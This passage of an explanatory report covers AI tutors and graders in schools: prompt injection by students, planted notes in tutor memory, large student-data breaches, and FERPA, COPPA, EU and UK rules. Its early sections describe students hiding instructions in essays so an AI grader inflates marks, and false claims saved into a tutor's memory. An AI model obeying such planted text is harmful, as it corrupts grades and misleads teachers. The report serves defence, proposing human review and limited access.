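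The second grader also reads the student's text, so a student who knows about the check can try to fool it. Chiang and colleagues worried that publishing the check's instructions would encourage such attempts. Telling GPT-4 what to look for probably also affected their results. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific papers, one system detected planted text in only 8 of 50 papers.

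Karjus and colleagues recommend human review as the defence. They expect a person would catch most injections, but didn't test this. A teacher who re-reads a random 10% of the work would have only a 10% chance of catching a student who cheats once. If he cheats on all 20 assignments in a year, she has an 88% chance of reading at least one of them. With 100 students and five minutes per essay, this takes her 50 minutes for each assignment. She would need to read the text that the model received, since hidden words won't appear on the page.

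She can also look for outliers, such as a student who usually gets 12 out of 27 and suddenly gets 24. Ordinary code can do this using earlier marks, which makes good use of a student's record without showing it to the AI. The check will flag some students who have simply improved, and it will miss anyone who has cheated from the start.

### What write access and stored notes change

The harm an attack does depends on where the score goes. If Tom tricks an AI into praising a practice essay, he mostly harms himself, by losing feedback he could have learned from. If the AI's score goes straight into the gradebook, he has changed an official record. His teacher may decide he needs no help, and if the marks determine who gets into an advanced class, another student may lose a place.

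The harm also adds up, because one message can work on many assignments. Suppose Tom would average 6 out of 10 over 20 homework essays without cheating. A single false 10 raises his average by only 0.2, but a message that works on every essay raises it to 10.

If the model can use a token that covers all of a teacher's courses, an injected message could also instruct it to change some other grade. Ordinary code can prevent this by choosing the student and the assignment itself, and accepting only a number within the allowed range from the model. An injection could still inflate Tom's mark for that essay, but it couldn't change anything else. Holding the mark back until his teacher approves it gives her a chance to catch an inflated mark.

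Injection is still possible when the tutor has no write access and a student's history is read-only, because the history can contain text that the student wrote, such as old essays and chats. If Tom put a message to the AI in an essay in October, the tutor receives the message again when software shows it the essay in March. The message can then change what the tutor tells Tom or reports to his teacher. Scores, dates and mastery levels are much safer to share, because a student can't write a sentence in a field that only holds a number.

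If an AI tutor writes its own memory, a prompt injection could last longer and look more trustworthy. Suppose Tom tells the tutor that his teacher wants all his work marked generously, and the tutor saves this as a fact about him. In later sessions, the note appears alongside the tutor's real instructions, without the original chat or any sign that the claim came from Tom. A screening model that checks only his new messages would miss it.

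Designers of AI agents already treat planted memories as a danger. Li and colleagues tested only single submissions, so their success rates can't be applied to stored notes. A developer can reduce the risk by recording who made each claim, letting notes expire and asking a teacher to approve any notes that affect how the AI treats a student. Keeping the tutor's notes away from the grader would be safer still. An injection can still manipulate a grader that receives only the rubric and the current essay, but it won't affect the grading of the next essay.

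## Student records, breaches and the law

A student who fools an AI grader changes his own mark, but someone who breaks into the software schools use can take the records of millions of students, including some who left years ago. Three large breaches since December 2024 show the possible harm from keeping one more record about a student, though none of them started with an AI tutor.

### PowerSchool, Canvas and California's tests

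PowerSchool sells student information systems, the databases where schools keep enrolment, contact details and often health notes. In December 2024, a hacker used a contractor's login to enter a PowerSchool support portal, moved from there into the databases of schools and districts, and copied personal information about current and former students. PowerSchool confirmed the use of the contractor's login in a letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025).

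In court records described by WBUR (2025), Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old college student, is accused of threatening to release the names, addresses, Social Security numbers and medical histories of 60 million students and 10 million teachers. The Record adds special education status to the list and reports that Lane demanded $2.9 million and was sentenced to four years in prison. About 5.2 million of the people affected were Canadian, according to findings by Ontario's privacy commissioner summarised in CHCH's *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach*.

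PowerSchool paid a ransom to have the data deleted. The hacker then tried to extort individual districts anyway, as Langreo and Prothero (2026) report in *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools*.

Instructure discovered a breach of Canvas on 29 April 2026. In *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026), the company says the attackers exploited a flaw in the handling of support tickets for free teacher accounts. They got usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages, but not course content or students' submissions. The University of Michigan's *Nationwide Canvas Security Incident FAQ* also lists student ID numbers among the data taken.

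The attackers claimed to have data from 9,000 schools, but that number is unconfirmed. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found about 154,000 people affected at three institutions, with the effect on a fourth still unclear, according to am730's *Canvas系統遭入侵 外洩事件影響4教學機構逾15萬師生*. More than 150 British institutions were also affected, but the damage there appears to have been limited, according to Scroxton (2026) in *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage*.

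Instructure announced an "agreement" under which the attackers returned the data and supplied logs of its destruction. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) wrote to the company that it understood the agreement to include a ransom, and that paying guarantees nothing. Given what happened to PowerSchool's customers, schools would be wise to assume that copies still exist.

The third breach hit ETS, a non-profit that helps run California's state tests. Intruders used one stolen login to copy files at various times between 22 May and 18 September 2026. CBS News' *California state testing data breach may impact millions of students, officials say* reports that the data included disability status, country of origin and test results, and covered everyone enrolled in the previous three school years. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers steal personal data of millions of California students in massive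 breach* (2026) reports that the breach also affected students who had left California as far back as 2006 without confirming a transfer to another school.

| Breach | Way in | Most sensitive data reported | Who confirmed the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool, December 2024 | A contractor's stolen login | Social Security numbers, medical histories, special education status | PowerSchool and Canadian regulators |
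| Canvas, April 2026 | A flaw involving free teacher accounts | Private messages | Instructure |
| ETS, May to September 2026 | A stolen login | Disability status, country of origin, test results | ETS and California's education department |

These explanations involve stolen passwords and an ordinary software flaw, and none involves AI. The Department of Education asked Instructure for its AI policies, but only as one item in a long list of security documents.

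### What a tutor's record would add

Using a tutor without memory or gradebook access wouldn't have protected anyone from the PowerSchool breach, because the schools' databases held the Social Security numbers either way. The relevant risk is the extra harm that a tutor with memory or gradebook access could cause by adding more information about each student and perhaps another company that stores it.

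The Canvas breach suggests that messages are the most important information to protect. The attackers got messages but not submissions, and people put things in messages that they would never put in a form. Tutoring chats are similar. If a student explains that he missed his homework because his parents were fighting, the chat log is much more sensitive than a record of right and wrong answers. A platform that keeps only scores and dates gives up little of the teaching value found so far, and a breach would expose far less.

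Keeping former students' records increases the damage from a breach. Suppose a district has 10,000 students and 800 leave each year. If its tutoring platform keeps records for 20 years after students leave, a breach exposes 26,000 people. Deleting them after one year reduces that number to 10,800. Former students' answers can still improve hints for others, as they did at CK-12, but that use doesn't require their names.

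Regulators also found that schools had given suppliers too much freedom. *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2025) reports that some or all of the school bodies had contracts without privacy and security terms, did not properly check PowerSchool's safeguards, and let its support staff reach student databases for longer than a repair required. Ontario's commissioner wrote that institutions can outsource some of their responsibilities but "cannot outsource their accountability" (quoted in CP24, 2025).

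The advice after the Canvas breach applies to AI tutors. Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026) told institutions to confirm that connected products had "no unnecessary access to student data" and passed on Instructure's recommendation to replace the keys that outside tools use. Attackers could steal such a key from a tutor that posts scores through LTI, but not from one with no connection to Canvas.

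### Vendors and children's data in the US

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects education records at American schools that receive federal education money. A school normally needs a parent's consent to disclose them. FERPA's regulations let it treat a vendor as one of its own officials instead, under three main conditions:

- The vendor does a job for which the school would otherwise use employees.
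- The school directly controls how the vendor uses and maintains the records.
- The vendor uses them only for the agreed purpose and doesn't pass them on without authority.

The Utah System of Higher Education's *Instructure Data Incident Public Notice* describes such an arrangement, in which its institutions contract with Instructure and provide the student data that Canvas needs. Officials may see only records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. A maths tutor clearly has such an interest in Tom's six attempts at multiplying by tens, but a school would struggle to justify giving it his whole file.

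FERPA also affects notes that the AI writes. The law exempts a teacher's private notes if she keeps them to herself as a memory aid. Notes that a company stores on its servers for an AI to read every week probably don't qualify, so Tom's parents could ask to see them and to have "drops the zero" corrected if it is wrong. Any chat log that the school or its vendor keeps may be an education record too.

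FERPA's weak point is enforcement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that families can't sue a school under the law. An office in the Department of Education investigates instead, and the department can withhold federal money if a school doesn't comply. It can also require schools to bar a vendor for at least five years if the vendor misuses records. After the Canvas breach, the office told Instructure that FERPA violations "likely occurred" and asked how many students were affected. FERPA sets no general deadline for deleting records, so it wouldn't by itself stop a platform from keeping Tom's answers until he is 30.

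The Federal Trade Commission's children's privacy rule, known as COPPA, does limit retention. It covers commercial online services that collect personal information from children under 13, so it would apply to a company tutoring Tom, who is ten. It generally doesn't apply to non-profits. Under the amended rule, which companies had to follow by 22 April 2026, a company may keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it collected the information, and never indefinitely. It must also have a written policy that states why it collects the information, the business need for keeping it and when it will be deleted.

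The rule doesn't set a number of days, so the retention period depends largely on the purpose. Noticing that Tom has been stuck for five weeks requires at least five weeks of dated attempts. Scheduling reviews might justify keeping dates until the course ends, or into the next year if that year's course builds on this one. It is hard to think of a tutoring purpose that would need his chats from age 10 when he is 13. The Taipei simulations, in which earlier modules added little, would also make a long retention period harder to defend.

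Schools can usually consent to the collection on parents' behalf, but only if the company uses the data for the school's educational purposes. The commission considered writing this practice into the amended rule but left it as guidance. In its view, a company needs separate consent from parents to give children's data to another company to train AI. A school should therefore ask whether the tutor's AI supplier trains on the conversations, even if the tutor has no memory.

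### Three tutors under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include AI systems intended to "evaluate learning outcomes", including when those outcomes are used to steer a student's learning. The high-risk duties are now due to take effect on 2 December 2027. Suppliers will have to manage risks, document the system, and build it to log its activity and allow human oversight. Schools that use such a system will have to assign competent people to oversee it.

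Memory isn't part of this definition, so calling a tutor stateless doesn't settle how the Act classes it. The classification depends on what the supplier intends the system to do:

| What the software does with Tom's work | Probable class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stateless tutor explains why 423 is wrong | Not high-risk | It helps with a problem and isn't meant to judge what he has learned |
| A tutor reads his record, estimates his mastery and chooses his next topic | High-risk | It evaluates his learning and steers what comes next |
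| An AI marks his essay and enters the grade | High-risk | It evaluates a learning outcome |
| Fixed code counts right answers against a key | Outside these rules | It only follows rules that people wrote |

The first row is the least certain. A stateless tutor also judges Tom's answer and adjusts its next question, which a strict regulator could call steering. Almost every tutor would then be high-risk, and the category would hardly distinguish giving a hint from issuing a report card. The stated reason for the category is that these systems can determine the course of a person's education and working life, which fits a grade or a decision about level much better than a hint about a missing zero.

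A tutor that uses the record only to phrase an explanation falls between the first two rows. If it starts with 47 × 30 because Tom got one in six right on multiplying by tens, it has arguably steered his learning. If it has stored only that he likes football, it hasn't evaluated him. So a tutor with memory can be low-risk, while an AI that marks a single essay and retains nothing afterwards can be high-risk.

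The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they do only minor or preparatory work and don't materially influence the decision. A supplier might claim this for an AI that drafts a grade for Tom's teacher to approve. The claim looks weak, because the Act's examples of preparatory work are tasks such as indexing and translating documents, and a draft of 8 out of 10 is likely to influence the grade she enters. The exemption also doesn't cover any listed system that profiles people, which in EU law means automatically using personal data to evaluate them. Estimating Tom's mastery would probably count as profiling.

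The last row follows the Act's definition of an AI system, which the European Commission explained in guidelines in 2025. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. ASSISTments' simple marking is therefore probably excluded, but the Taipei algorithm is probably covered because it learned from earlier students' data, even though it did not converse with students. Suppliers can keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class by giving it no role in assessment, but the program that chooses the problems may still be high-risk.

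### The UK's product safety standards

The UK education department's product safety standards for generative AI in schools are guidance, not legislation, and they apply to a stateless tutor too. They cover areas including filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. Suppliers should assess the risks to personal data, let administrators give users different levels of permission, and not use pupils' data for commercial purposes, including further training of a model, without a lawful basis. A 2026 revision added standards on children's cognitive and emotional development. These are relevant to the problem in the Turkish trial, where students did worse after letting an AI think for them.

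Monitoring conflicts with data minimisation. Under the standards, a product should alert staff when a pupil seems to disclose a safeguarding problem, and report attempts to reach prohibited content. If Tom types that somebody is hurting him, an adult has to find out, so part of the conversation must be passed to a person and probably kept on file. But the tutor doesn't need to read that file later, so a school can keep a safeguarding log that only a few trained staff can open, delete routine chats quickly and give the AI no memory.

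### Who could hold the record

If a school does want the tutor to use Tom's history, somebody has to store it. The four likely holders have different weaknesses:

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The school | Parents know whom to ask, and the school can limit access | It often relies on a vendor's software and support staff, as with PowerSchool |
| The tutoring platform | It already has the answers and can estimate mastery in ordinary code | One breach can reach many schools |
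| The student's device | Breaking into one device exposes few students | The record can be lost or altered, and his teacher can't easily see it |
| The AI provider | Notes can carry over with little work by the platform | It adds a company that the school may not deal with directly |

Even if Tom's record is kept on his own device, the software has to send the relevant part to the AI provider unless the model also runs on the device. Storing records this way would also mix up students who share a device, as those in Sierra Leone did. And a student who can edit his own record can change it to say that he has mastered everything, or add an instruction for the tutor.

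For most schools, the platform seems the most practical place to keep scores and dates, with the school deciding who sees them and when the platform deletes them. The AI provider needs much less. When Tom asks about 47 × 36, the platform's code can send "multiplying by tens: one of six correct, last tried Tuesday" under a random ID, without his name. A breach of the AI provider would then expose much less about him, though a breach of the platform could still expose his scores and dates. Keeping the record on the platform would also let the school change AI providers without moving it.

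### A record that follows the student

In that arrangement, the platform has access only to the work Tom does on it. If he practises multiplication in one program at school and another at home, both may miss that he has been stuck for five weeks. When he changes school, a new tutor starts with no information about him. Liu, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Context*, propose a record that would move with the student between AI tools. Most of them work at Rice University, home of OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks that is building the idea into its own learning platform.

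The record Liu and colleagues propose would cover much more than scores, including misconceptions, motivation, anxiety and social background over the short, medium and long term. AI tools would read it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside data. They argue that today's tools are "context-blind", and that students waste time "re-proving their unique needs" to each new one. The argument is strongest for needs that a student has trouble explaining. For example, a child who reads slowly shouldn't have to fail three word problems in every new program before the program shortens its sentences.

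Their evidence for storing so much is thinner. In one test, they had a model generate 35 tutoring conversations with simulated students and gave the text to a second model, which tried to work out each student's traits:

| What the second model had to identify | Correct |
|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% |
| Misconception | 91.4% |
| Conscientiousness | 68.6% |
| Language proficiency | 60% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a lasting record is needed for the traits that take longest to appear. But in the same results, one conversation usually revealed a student's misconceptions, which are the most useful information for teaching maths, so a tutor may not need a record of them. The results also suggest that a stolen chat log could reveal a student's anxiety even if nobody had written "anxious" in his profile. Both points are tentative because the first model was instructed to show these traits,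 and real ten-year-olds show them less readily.

Another of their tests also suggests that a model may adapt to the wrong part of a profile. Removing a made-up hobby from the profile changed the model's choice of teaching strategies by 0.273 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing the student's ability to keep up effort changed it by only 0.080. Irrelevant details in a portable record would also add to the harm from a breach. Liu and colleagues propose selecting from the record and compressing it before the AI sees it, which would help with both problems if the selection works.

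The broader objection is that designers know more about building such records than about controlling them. *Always-On Agents* coded 435 works relevant to AI agents with persistent memory and found that they concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up. That is a finding about research on agents in general, and a school product could have better controls than the literature suggests. Still, the survey's six questions about any stored item are hard to answer for a note such as "Tom gets anxious in tests":

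- *Authority*: who allowed the note to affect his lessons?
- *Scope*: may his science tutor use it, or only his maths tutor?
- *Mutability*: can he or his parents change it?
- *Provenance*: did a teacher write it, or did an AI infer it from one bad afternoon?
- *Recoverability*: if it was wrong, can anyone undo the decisions that relied on it?
- *Actionability*: is it evidence to consider or an instruction to follow?

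Moving the record between tools makes the answers harder to enforce. If five programs have read the note, deleting the original may leave it in their chat logs, in AI summaries of those logs and in estimates that used it. The survey gives the example of a deletion request that has "only partly propagated". Liu and colleagues plan to do their research inside protected data stores, but a classroom tool has to receive the information to use it.

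A smaller portable record would avoid much of this. It could hold the skill, the date, the result and whether the student had help, but no personality traits or chat text. That would let a new tutor schedule reviews and detect five weeks without progress. A slow reader could choose to add a request for short sentences. Somebody would still have to run the record, and Liu and colleagues leave students, instructors and others to work out who owns and hosts it. A school would need to know both before it sent Tom's answers anywhere.
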